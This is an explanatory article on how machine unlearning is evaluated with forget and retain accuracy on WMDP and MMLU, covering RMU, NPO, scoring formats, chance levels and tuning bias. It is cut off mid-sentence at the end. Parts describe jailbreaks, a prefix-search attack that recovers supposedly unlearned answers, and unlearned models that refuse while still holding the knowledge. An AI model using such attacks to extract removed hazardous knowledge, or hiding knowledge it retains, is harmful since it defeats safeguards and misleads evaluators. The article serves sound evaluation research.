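# Forget and retain accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks: what these measures of machine unlearning miss

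## What are forget accuracy and retain accuracy?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The model before the change is the base model, and the model after it is the unlearned model. Researchers usually judge the change with two multiple-choice tests. Forget accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly on the test of knowledge it should lose, and retain accuracy is the share it answers correctly on the test of knowledge it should keep. With four options per question, random guessing gives an average accuracy of 25%, called the chance level. A successful method should therefore lower forget accuracy to about the chance level and leave retain accuracy unchanged.

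Forget accuracy and retain accuracy don't mean much separately. A method can reduce forget accuracy to 25% by ruining the model, or retain accuracy can be fully preserved by leaving the model unchanged. The two measures are informative together because a method has to do well on both at once.

In machine unlearning, "forget set" and "retain set" can each mean either the training documents that an unlearning method uses or the test questions that researchers score the model on afterwards. The documents and the questions can come from quite different sources, as they do in the most influential experiments.

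### Why make a model forget

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) gives three reasons to remove knowledge from a model. Web-scale training text contains personal information, which European data protection law lets people ask to have deleted. It also contains copyrighted work and knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Concern about serious harm has shaped forget and retain accuracy.

AI companies already train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The objection to relying on refusals is that the knowledge stays in the model, where a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the safeguards) can reach it. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, made this the main argument for unlearning, since a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer holds. The paper behind the announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), adds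 that unlearning could remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release, and could protect a company that lets customers fine-tune its model (train it further on their own data). Much of the knowledge also has good uses, above all in computer security, so the paper proposes keeping the base model available to approved users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

The obvious way to make a model that lacks some knowledge is to train it again from scratch without the relevant text. That model would also be the ideal reference for checking methods that avoid retraining. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves, on any input, like one retrained on the retained data alone. But training a large model is very expensive, and a developer would have to repeat it for each new deletion request. Hazardous knowledge is also spread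 widely across the training corpora, so *KUDA* gives no retrained reference for it.

Their results on MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, show why a reference score is useful. The half of MUSE about the Harry Potter books starts from a model whose original training data did not include the benchmark's text, fine-tunes a copy on that text, and treats the original model as approximately equal to a retrained one. On questions about the books, the fine-tuned copy scores 58.8 and the original scores 28.9. Since a model that never trained on this text still scores well above zero, an unlearning method should lower the score to about 29 rather than to zero.

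Nobody has such a reference for hazardous biology or cybersecurity, so researchers use chance-level accuracy instead. This assumes that a model without the knowledge would do no better than guessing.

### The two question sets

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a general knowledge test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020. It covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and every question has four options. One management question asks which writer is associated with "hygiene factors", and the correct answer is Frederick Herzberg. The other options are D.C. McClelland, Abraham Maslow and Douglas McGregor. Developers had reported MMLU scores as a rough measure of general ability for years before anyone used the test for unlearning, so it was a natural choice for measuring retain accuracy.

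WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a newer set that a consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote for this purpose. It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues intended it both to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model holds and to benchmark methods that try to remove it.

The WMDP questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge because a public test of truly dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous. They cover material that is closely related to the hazard, correlates with it or forms one component of it. Domain experts flagged any question they thought sensitive, and the team dropped those. Two further experts then checked every biology and chemistry question. The hope is that a method which removes the related knowledge also removes the dangerous part. The Center for AI Safety reports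 some support for this, having found that unlearning also removed what the model knew on the private questions that the experts had held back. Still, forget accuracy on WMDP measures the hazard only indirectly, since it uses answers to four-option questions as a proxy for knowledge, and that knowledge as a proxy for the hazard.

### Which questions go on which side

The most common setup uses WMDP as the forget test and all of MMLU as the retain test. It takes no extra work and gives one accuracy score for each test, though most papers report separate WMDP scores for biology and cybersecurity.

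A finer-grained approach still measures forget accuracy on WMDP, but measures retain accuracy separately on the MMLU subjects closest to it. Li and colleagues chose college biology and virology for the biology questions, and college computer science and computer security for the cybersecurity questions. These adjacent subjects are close to the forgotten knowledge, but a model should retain them. The choice mattered because accuracy on virology and computer security fell steeply while the overall MMLU score hardly changed.

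The forget and retain questions can also both come from MMLU. Li and colleagues describe three such settings in an appendix. In each, a method should unlearn two or three subjects and retain the rest. They report results separately for the subjects most closely related to the unlearned ones. The last column gives their results for RMU, the unlearning method they propose, on Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters.

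| Setting | Subjects to forget | Adjacent subjects to keep | Forget accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | High school macroeconomics, high school microeconomics | Econometrics | 60.2% → 27.3% |
| Law | International law, professional law | Jurisprudence | 56.7% → 27.8% |
| Physics | High school physics, conceptual physics, college physics | High school mathematics, college mathematics | 38.8% → 27.0% |

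The training text came from openly licensed textbooks ranging from high school to graduate level. After unlearning, accuracy in all three settings is within three points of chance, but the starting points differ. Zephyr-7B answered only 38.8% of the physics questions correctly before unlearning, less than 14 points above chance. Physics is therefore a weak test on this model, because there was so little knowledge to remove. Economics is a much more demanding test because the model started 35 points above chance.

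In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tried to make a model forget a much broader subject, biology as a whole. The forget test consists of ten MMLU subjects: high school and college biology, college and professional medicine, anatomy, clinical knowledge, medical genetics, virology, nutrition and human aging. The rest of MMLU is the retain test. A sample question from the forget test asks which structures a dentist should be able to see on a panoramic X-ray, and a model that has forgotten biology should not know the answer.

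Doshi and Stickland took their training text from Wikipedia, using articles under biology categories for the forget set and articles on history, philosophy and concepts in physics for the retain set. They deliberately left in irrelevant biology articles, such as biographies of biologists, to test whether the methods worked on messy data.

The MMLU-only splits are practical because their content is harmless, so researchers can publish every question and answer, and because both sides share one format and one source. But they are less realistic. Economics and law are fairly self-contained subjects, which is partly why Li and colleagues picked their three settings, while the hazardous part of virology is closely connected to the part that a medical student needs.

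### How the methods work

Most unlearning methods briefly train the model further on an objective with two terms. One term pushes the model away from the forget text, the other keeps its behavior on the retain text stable, and a weight sets the balance between them. The methods differ in what they change in the model.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes on activations, the internal numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes to the next. Li and colleagues pick one layer and draw a random direction $u$, which stays fixed throughout. Training then minimises

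$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation of the model in training, $h_0(x)$ is the activation of the frozen base model on the same text, $c$ sets how large the target is and $\alpha$ is the weight. The first term drives activations on forget text towards a large, meaningless vector, which the later layers cannot make sense of. The second keeps activations on retain text close to what they were. Only three layers of the network change, the chosen one and the two before it. That makes RMU cheap, and it also leaves most of the original network exactly as it was, which bears on whether the knowledge has really gone.

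Gradient-based methods push on the output. Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text, and gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget text, lowering that probability step by step. The trouble is that nothing tells it when to stop. A log-probability can fall without limit, so the training signal keeps pulling long after the model has stopped producing the text, and the model often collapses into nonsense. Adding a term for the retain text helps somewhat. LLMU, a method that appears in several of the comparisons, works along these lines. Negative preference optimization (NPO) deals with the problem at its root by comparing the model with its own starting point. Fang and colleagues write its loss as

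$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the base model, $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a setting that controls how sharply the loss responds. As the forget text becomes much less probable than it was at the start, the ratio goes to zero and so does the loss. The push fades once it has done its work, and NPO drifts towards collapse more slowly than gradient ascent does.

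None of these experiments trains the method on the test questions. Li and colleagues ruled that out because they wanted methods that could remove knowledge of a whole field using a limited sample of it. For biology, their forget text was a collection of research papers, the same ones the question writers had drawn on. Their retain text was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also assembled a retain collection of ordinary biology papers, but they left it out because RMU did better when the forget and retain texts had little in common. As a result, the only basis in training for keeping college biology while removing hazardous virology was the difference between the research papers and general encyclopaedia text.

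### The result that set the standard

The benchmark has two releases, and their figures are not interchangeable. The version that the Center for AI Safety announced in 2024 had 4,157 questions and came with a method called CUT, which steered activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. The version that Li and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July has 3,668 questions and came with a different method, RMU. This version dropped 247 biology questions, 238 cybersecurity questions and 4 chemistry questions. RMU replaced CUT because CUT's effect turned out to depend on making the activations larger, and steering in a random direction worked just as well.

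The table shows results for RMU on three open models and, for comparison, three older methods on Zephyr-7B. The two WMDP columns give forget accuracy and the MMLU column gives retain accuracy, all as percentages. The model's answer to each question is whichever of the four letters it assigns the highest probability. MT-Bench tests conversation, with GPT-4 grading the replies. GPT-4 itself scored 9.13 on it.

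| Model | Method | MMLU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | none (base model) | 58.1 | 63.7 | 44.0 | 7.33 |
| | LLMU | 44.7 | 59.5 | 39.5 | 1.00 |
| | SCRUB | 51.2 | 43.8 | 39.3 | 1.43 |
| | SSD | 40.7 | 50.2 | 35.0 | 5.48 |
| | RMU | 57.1 | 31.2 | 28.2 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | none (base model) | 72.6 | 75.3 | 49.7 | 7.65 |
| | RMU | 70.6 | 30.7 | 29.0 | 7.59 |
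| Mixtral-8x7B | none (base model) | 68.2 | 74.8 | 52.0 | 8.30 |
| | RMU | 67.1 | 34.0 | 30.8 | 8.17 |

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by 32.5 points on biology and one point on MMLU. For Yi-34B, the drops were 44.6 points on biology and two on MMLU. None of the older methods came close to these results. LLMU lowered MMLU accuracy by 13 points but biology accuracy by only about four. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on activations from models unlearned with RMU, and these were only slightly better than chance at identifying the right answers.

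Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on the WMDP chemistry questions both before and after RMU, so the method had not broken the model's ability to answer WMDP-style questions in general.

The table calls for some caution. SCRUB and SSD began as methods for image classifiers, and the team had to adapt them to language, so the gap between RMU and the other methods partly reflects how few unlearning methods for language models existed in early 2024. The MMLU scores also need to be read alongside the MT-Bench scores. After SCRUB, Zephyr-7B still scored 51.2% on MMLU, a loss of about seven points, which looks like moderate damage. But its MT-Bench conversation score fell from 7.33 to 1.43, close to the 1.00 it scored after LLMU. Apparently, a model can lose most of its ability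 to hold a conversation and still choose the right answer reasonably often, so retain accuracy alone would have missed the loss.

Researchers also use the pair of scores to choose which models to report. Unlearning methods have several settings that greatly affect the results. Doshi and Stickland tried settings and saved versions of the model until one had a forget accuracy under 20%, an MMLU accuracy above 50% and an MT-Bench score above 5, which took roughly ten runs for each combination of method, model and data. A forget accuracy under 20% is below chance, which can happen if a model fails to answer. Li and colleagues likewise searched over settings for every method they compared. A reported pair of scores is therefore usually the best of many attempts at those same scores, and some of the apparent success will come from this selection.

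### The same scores in 2026

Researchers still report both accuracies on newer models. Fang and colleagues test their method on Zephyr-7B again and extend the work to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They measure forgetting by accuracy on WMDP, with 25% as the ideal, and retention by accuracy on MMLU. Pan and Wang report the same two accuracies on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3-8B, and describe this as standard practice. All of these models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, which makes them smaller than the 34-billion-parameter Yi model of 2024 and far smaller than the systems that companies now sell. Neither paper examines how the scores behave on a frontier model.

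Pan and Wang's experiment is harder than the original one. They make deletion requests one after another, first for biology, then cybersecurity, then chemistry, and score the model at the end.

| Method | Qwen3-14B: WMDP biology | Qwen3-14B: MMLU | Llama-3-8B: WMDP biology | Llama-3-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 79.6 | 74.7 | 69.7 | 60.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.5 | 23.9 | 28.8 | 30.2 |
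| NPO | 26.3 | 25.1 | 27.9 | 31.5 |
| RMU | 46.1 | 59.9 | 29.3 | 26.4 |
| ICCU (as a filter) | 27.1 | 73.1 | 25.6 | 60.6 |

On forget accuracy alone, gradient ascent would be the best method for Qwen3-14B, but it leaves the model with an MMLU accuracy of 23.9%, about what random guessing would give. NPO does hardly better, even though it is designed to limit such damage. RMU, which looked precise on Zephyr-7B in 2024, leaves a good deal of biology knowledge in Qwen3-14B and destroys nearly all general knowledge in Llama-3-8B. The three rounds of unlearning must account for part of this, and the models differ too. RMU is also a baseline here in a paper that proposes a competing method, as LLMU, SCRUB and SSD were in Li and colleagues' table, so the comparison deserves the same caution.

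ICCU, in the last row, does not change the model. It sorts the forget text into topics, has a language model write a refusal rule for each topic, and checks incoming questions against the rules. Pan and Wang acknowledge that the knowledge remains in the weights and that an outer layer only keeps it from coming out, so ICCU is not unlearning in the sense used here. It still has the best pair of scores in the table, with forget accuracy within about two points of chance on both models and MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. A filter in front of an unchanged model can score as well as real removal because both accuracies depend only on the system's answers.

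## How is the score computed, and what does a score near 25% mean?

These tests usually use letter scoring. The evaluation software reads the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

The question is which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun, and the options are A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars and D. Jupiter. The software puts a line naming the subject above the question, lists the four options below it and ends the text with the word "Answer:". A language model responds to any text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose it assigns these:

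| Next token | A | B | C | D | anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

B is the most probable of the four letters and also the correct answer, so the model gets the question right. The software ignores the 0.30 probability on other tokens, such as "The" or "I", and how much more probable B is than the other letters. If the four letters had probabilities of 0.0002, 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the software would still count B as the model's answer, although the model would almost certainly have written something else if it had generated its own answer.

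Accuracy is the share of questions on which the top letter is the right one:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}p(\ell\mid x_i)=y_i\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $x_i$ is the text of question $i$, $y_i$ is its correct letter, and the term in brackets is 1 when the two letters match and 0 otherwise. The same formula gives both forget and retain accuracy. Pan and Wang pool MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, and Fang and colleagues also use the overall proportion correct, so a subject with many questions affects the score more than one with 100.

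### What the standard software fixes

Small changes in how a question is worded or laid out can change a model's answer. Li and colleagues therefore ran their tests with version 0.4.2 of LM Evaluation Harness, a program that includes published prompts for MMLU and many other benchmarks. Each benchmark has a file that fixes the text around the question, the list of options and the position of the correct one. By default, the program also inserts a single space before the answer, according to its guide *your first task*. This matters because many models treat "B" and " B" as different tokens. The program reports two accuracies by default, one adjusted for the length of the options, but they are equal when every option is a single letter. Anyone who changes a benchmark file in a way that breaks comparisons should raise its version number, according to the program's *Task Configuration Reference*.

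The user also decides whether to put solved examples before the question (Li and colleagues used none) and whether to score letters or written answers. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a version of the benchmark in the UK government's evaluation library, has the model write its answer. The user can set the temperature (how random the writing is) and cap the number of questions. Two papers can therefore report "WMDP accuracy" for the same model but measure it differently. For example, an unusable written answer counts as wrong, whereas letter scoring would still have picked a letter.

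### From accuracy to known answers

A model with 65% accuracy doesn't know 65% of the answers, because some of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. It then gets a quarter of the rest right, so

$$\text{accuracy}=k+\frac{1-k}{4},\qquad k=\frac{\text{accuracy}-0.25}{0.75}.$$

An accuracy of 65% gives $k = 0.40/0.75$, or about 53%. An accuracy of 30% gives $k = 0.05/0.75$, or about 7%.

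Correcting for guessing changes how some results from 2024 look. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%, which corresponds to a fall in $k$ from 52% to 8%. The same model's cybersecurity accuracy was 44.0% before unlearning, so by this estimate it knew only a quarter of those answers. The correction makes retain losses look worse. LLMU cut Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 44.7%, a drop of less than a quarter, but $k$ fell from 44% to 26%, a loss of about 40% of what the model knew.

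The formula assumes that the model either knows an answer completely or has no idea. It also assumes that the model always picks the right letter when it knows the answer, that it guesses evenly among all four options when it doesn't, and that nothing in the wording gives the answer away. None of this is quite true of real models, and partial knowledge causes the most trouble. Take a model that can rule out one wrong option on 60% of the questions and then guesses among the other three. On the remaining 40% it guesses among all four. Its accuracy is

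$$0.6\times\tfrac{1}{3}+0.4\times\tfrac{1}{4}=0.30,$$

the same 30% as before. This model knows no answer outright, yet it knows something relevant to most of the test. The value of $k$ is a useful rescaling of accuracy, and "the model still knows 7% of the answers" is only one of several things it could mean.

### How far from 25% is far?

Even a model that guesses on every question will rarely score exactly 25%. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by luck, is

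$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the expected accuracy and $N$ the number of questions. The last column of the table gives the score two standard errors above chance, which a pure guesser would exceed only about once in forty tests.

| Test | Questions | Standard error at 25% | Two standard errors above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | about 14,000 | 0.4 points | 25.7% |
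| WMDP cybersecurity | 1,987 | 1.0 points | 26.9% |
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 1.2 points | 27.4% |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 2.1 points | 29.3% |
| A single subject with 100 questions | 100 | 4.3 points | 33.7% |

A score of 30% on the biology questions is about four standard errors above chance, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Li and colleagues describe RMU's results on Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B as near random, which is true in comparison with the base models' scores. But all six of RMU's WMDP scores, on three models and two subjects, are more than three standard errors above 25%, so something in those models or in the questions still favoured the right answers. The lowest score was 28.2%, for Zephyr-7B on cybersecurity.

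Scores on single subjects are much noisier. With 100 questions, the standard error is 4.3 points at 25% accuracy and 5 points at 50%, so a three-point change in either direction means very little. For example, Mixtral-8x7B went from 64% to 67% on college computer science after RMU, but this is not good evidence that unlearning improved its knowledge of the subject.

Comparisons between a base model and its unlearned version are more precise than these figures suggest, because both models answer the same questions and most of the luck cancels out. If unlearning changes whether the model is right on 5% of MMLU's questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is only about 0.2 points, so even a one-point fall would be a real loss. But the formula covers only luck in the choice of questions and in guessing. Repeating the unlearning with a different random seed can produce a different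 model, and a paper that trains one model per method doesn't show how large that difference is.

### Five kinds of model that score about 25%

Suppose forget accuracy really is 25%, within sampling error. At least five kinds of model would produce that score.

- A model that does not know the answers, which is the aim of unlearning.
- A model that declines to answer. It puts most of its probability on the opening words of a refusal, and letter scoring ranks whatever is left over for the four letters. If the refusal training has scrambled their order, accuracy falls to about chance.
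- A model that has collapsed and can't answer questions about anything.
- A model that has lost the link between answers and letters. It may still hold that Mercury has the shortest year, but no longer connect Mercury with B. Text scoring, which compares the probabilities of the full option texts, could detect this.
- A model that picks the same letter every time.

Training a model to refuse doesn't always lower its score. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a method that trains a model to reply that it doesn't know. The model often refused open questions about the forgotten subject, but its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions stayed well above the hoped-for 25%. The model still had the knowledge, and letter scoring could detect it because the model didn't have to write an answer.

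An intact model can also score at chance, as it did behind Pan and Wang's filter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also use a filter in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*. When it recognises a question about the forbidden subject, it corrupts the numbers that represent the question before the model processes them, rather than refusing to answer. They suggest random guessing as the target for multiple-choice tests.

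Collapse is easy to see in written answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used gradient ascent to make a small model forget facts about invented people. When asked what one person's parents did for a living, the model repeated the word "always" over and over. This reply scored 0.00, the best possible score for forgetting, on all three of the benchmark's automatic measures. The problem would be even harder to see with letter scoring, because one of the four letters has the highest probability whatever state the model is in.

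If a model always picks the same letter, its score depends entirely on how often that letter is correct. If the correct answer to the 1,273 biology questions were A 290 times, B 310 times, C 345 times and D 328 times, a model that always picked A would get 22.8%, and one that always picked C would get 27.1%. On a 100-question test where the four letters are correct 18, 24, 27 and 31 times, such a model could score from 18% to 31%, depending on its letter. The 31% would look like leftover knowledge and the 18% like very thorough forgetting, though neither model used the questions to choose its answers.

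Gu and colleagues found unlearned models that seemed to choose answers by position. They added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions, and some models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods chose it very often. The team then kept the option in the same place but replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. If the models had meant "I don't know", they should have stopped choosing it. A high rate for both versions would mean that they were choosing by position. When the team shuffled the five options, the models' rate of choosing the special option dropped towards chance, which supported this explanation. Counting how often a model picks each letter, or shuffling the options, takes little effort and would expose many such cases in ordinary forget tests too.

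Retain accuracy helps detect general collapse, and would also detect an inability to match letters to answers if it affected every subject. It would not reveal damage limited to questions about the forgotten subject, which is where unlearning methods are designed to act.

### Why below 25% is not better

A model can only score far below 25% if it has some information about which option is right, so 10% is not a better result than 25%. On a test with 1,273 questions, 10% is about twelve standard errors below chance. Someone could discard the model's choice on each question and guess among the other three options, which would give an accuracy of $0.90/3 = 30\%$. The same method would give 33% with a model that scored 0%, but only 25% with a model that had no knowledge and guessed.

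A score below 25% can have innocent explanations, which are worth ruling out first. When models write their answers, refusals and nonsense count as wrong and can pull accuracy towards zero. A model that always picks the same letter will score low if that letter is rarely correct, and some questions have a wrong option that looks more plausible than the right one. But a cut-off like Doshi and Stickland's 20% could also let through a model that still has the knowledge and has learned to avoid the correct option.

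### Ranking methods on two scores

Many papers nevertheless treat lower forget accuracy as better, no matter how low it falls. The WMDP paper's results table marks its forget columns with a downward arrow. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) defines the effectiveness of unlearning on the news half of MUSE as one minus accuracy, so zero accuracy gets the best score.

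The other difficulty is that each method gets two scores, one for forgetting and one for retention, and often no method does best on both. Yan and colleagues found that gradient ascent and NPO forgot a great deal but also lost other knowledge, while two other methods kept more and forgot less. To rank them, one has to decide how much other knowledge to give up for a given amount of forgetting, and a company worried about bioweapons may well decide differently from one that sells a tutoring service.

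Some researchers build the decision into a formula. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, use a deviation score that they take from earlier work:

$$\text{DS}=100\times\sqrt{F^2+(1-R)^2}$$

where $F$ is the score on the forget side, $R$ is the score on the retain side, and a lower result is better. They analyse it on measures of how closely a model's output matches a reference text, for which zero is a natural minimum. It would be a mistake to carry it over to four-option accuracy. A model with a forget accuracy of 25% and a retain accuracy of 57% would get 49.7. A model with 5% and 55% would get 45.3, which counts as better, although it retains less and its forget accuracy is suspiciously low.

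In Pan and Wang's results, the base Qwen3-14B model gets 79.6% on WMDP biology and 74.7% on MMLU, for a deviation score of 83.5. After gradient ascent, it answers both tests at about chance level and its deviation score is 80.3. Lower deviation scores are better, so the formula ranks the damaged model slightly above the original.

An obvious repair is to measure how far forget accuracy is from chance and how far retain accuracy falls below the base model's, then add the two, so that lower is better. Liu and colleagues do something similar when they tune their system, minimising the gap between its score and the score they would expect from a model that never saw the forget data. For Qwen3-14B, the repaired formula gives 54.6 for the base model and 50.8 after gradient ascent, so it still rates the ruined model as better. The repair does fix the treatment of scores below chance. But any formula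 of this kind has to assign a weight to general knowledge, and this one gives it about the same weight as hazardous biology. Reporting both accuracies at least lets readers choose the weights themselves.

### Tuning on the test questions

A method's rank also depends on its settings, which researchers often choose using the same scores they report. They do this partly because the training loss is a poor guide to those scores. Yang and colleagues found that the loss kept moving in one direction while the test scores first improved and then got worse.

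In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues tuned LLMU on Zephyr-7B by trying four learning rates, three training lengths and three weights, for a total of 36 combinations. They also tried 36 combinations for SSD and at least 18 for SCRUB. For RMU, they tried three training lengths, searched over which layer to disturb, from the third to the last, and tuned the weight on the retain text. They then plotted WMDP accuracy against MMLU accuracy for the models from the search, using the first release of the benchmark and an earlier version of their own method, and their method gave the best combinations of the two scores. Their account of the search doesn't mention separate questions for choosing the settings, so the WMDP questions could still have influenced which model they reported, even though they kept those questions out of training.

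Part of the resulting bias comes from chance. If 36 settings produced equally good models with independent errors in their scores, the best-looking one would on average appear about 2.1 standard errors better than it was, or roughly 2.5 points on the biology questions. In practice the effect would be smaller, because similar models tend to get the same questions right. It can't explain a drop of more than 30 points like RMU's, but it could easily decide the order of two methods that are a point or two apart, as is common in recent papers.

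I expect the larger problem is that a search on these scores cannot distinguish ignorance from the other four conditions that give 25%.

 

A setting that only breaks the link between letters and answers scores as well as one that removes the knowledge, and if the first is easier to find, the search will tend to find it. Trying more candidates makes this more likely, and each candidate can take very little time to test. Yang and colleagues blend the weights of models they have already trained and keep a blend only if its deviation score remains acceptable. On one small model, a training run took about ten minutes, while checking a candidate on a single measure took three seconds.

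Unequal tuning effort also distorts comparisons. Fang and colleagues took the settings for their competitors on WMDP from earlier publications, but Yang and colleagues found that the best settings for one model or dataset often fail on another. RMU's own settings also vary by model. The number that controls how large the disturbed activations should be was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for Yi-34B. A competing method with borrowed settings may therefore look worse than it is.

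The remedy is to choose settings on one set of questions and report results on another. Liu and colleagues trained their classifier for WMDP on synthetic questions, tuned it on a separate validation set and did not use the real forget questions until the final evaluation. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' activations using half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The same split would work for choosing settings. It would leave about 637 biology questions for the final score and raise the standard error at chance from 1.2 to 1.7 points. That small increase is worth accepting because the final score would come from questions that the search had not used.

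## Does the result depend on how the question is asked?

Letter scoring does not distinguish a model that has lost an answer from one that has only lost the link between the answer and its letter. Researchers can check which has happened by reading the model's answer in another way. The four common ways to do this can give different results for the same model and question.

### Four ways to read an answer

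Letter scoring ranks only the four letters. A stricter version counts a question as correct only if the right letter is the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary, which has nearly 32,000 tokens for Zephyr-7B. A model that would have written something other than a letter gets no credit.

Text scoring leaves the letters out. The model gets the question, usually without the options, and the software computes how probable the full text of each option is as a continuation. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long options tend to lose simply because they have more tokens. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens:

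$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4\}}\;\frac{1}{|a|}\,\log p(a\mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the texts of the options and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in option $a$. For example, in a question about why Mercury has such a short year, the correct option might have six tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, which gives a total probability of $0.5^6$, or about 0.016. A wrong option with three tokens at 0.3 each has a total of 0.027, so it would be selected without the length correction. With the correction, the correct option is selected, because its average log-probability per token is −0.69, compared with −1.20 for the wrong one. Some researchers divide by the number of characters instead of tokens, which can change the selected option again.

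In free generation, the model writes an answer and a person or a program checks it. Feng and colleagues have the model always write its most probable next token, and they accept the answer if its text corresponds to the correct option. Others use a second language model as a judge, which allows for different wordings but adds the judge's own mistakes.

A model that knows nothing averages 25% under letter scoring and text scoring, but close to zero when it has to write the answer without seeing any options. An accuracy of 20% is therefore below chance when the model sees the options, but a sign that it still knows a fifth of the answers when it doesn't.

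### Ordinary models are sensitive to format too

Accuracy can differ between question formats even without unlearning, so a gap alone doesn't show that unlearning caused it. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, none of them unlearned. Their average MMLU accuracy was 63.6% with letter scoring and 40.1% with length-corrected text scoring. Corrected for guessing, these scores correspond to knowing 51% and 20% of the answers.

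Much of the gap arises because some questions only make sense when the model can see the options. One example in the paper asks which option best describes a renewable energy source, and offers coal, oil, solar and natural gas. With text scoring, the model has to give "Solar" a higher probability than "Coal" without seeing the options. A question with "none of the above" among its answers makes even less sense in this form. Text scoring gave higher accuracy on questions that ask for the ending of an everyday story. On HellaSwag, a test of this kind, the same models averaged 34.4% with letter scoring and 70.8% with text scoring. Putting solved examples before the question narrowed these gaps, but even ten examples often did not close them.

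The gap between multiple-choice and open-ended accuracy is smaller for larger and newer models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 50 MMLU questions with and without the answer options. Accuracy was 85.4% in multiple choice and 76.2% in open-ended form, a difference of 9.2 points, and each model did between 7 and 11 points better in multiple choice.

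Part of that difference comes from the test itself. Software picked out the letter in the multiple-choice answers, while a language model graded the open-ended ones, so the comparison mixes a change of format with a change of grader. Three questions also referred to options that the open-ended version omitted. When Gringras removed them, the gap among answers to direct questions fell from 8.8 points to 6.0. On a test of social bias, the models scored 4.8 points higher in the open-ended version, so which format produces higher scores also depends on the subject.

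In these results, the size of the effect depends on the model, the questions and the grading, so subtracting a fixed number of points, such as 9 or 23, from an unlearned model's letter accuracy cannot predict its score in another format.

### When only the letters come back

Unlearned models can show much larger disagreements. Feng and colleagues examined an attack in which a search program builds a prefix, a string of text placed before every question and meant to bring back the lost answers. With the prefix, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 53.9% by letter scoring, not far below the base model's level, but only 26.3% when they checked the text of the answers.

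Feng and colleagues think the attack may have raised multiple-choice accuracy without showing that the model still had the knowledge. They also suspect that a prefix can itself give the model answers, which would be information injection. Someone who saw only the letter result could therefore wrongly conclude that unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge and removed little of it.

How much the 26.3% supports their view depends on what they measured, which the paper describes in two ways. The main text refers to checking the model's generated answers, while the caption of the corresponding plot refers to text scoring. With text scoring, 26.3% is about chance and there is no sign of knowledge. With freely written answers, it would mean that the model answered about a quarter of the questions correctly with no options to guess from, which would be a substantial amount of knowledge for a supposedly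 unlearned model.

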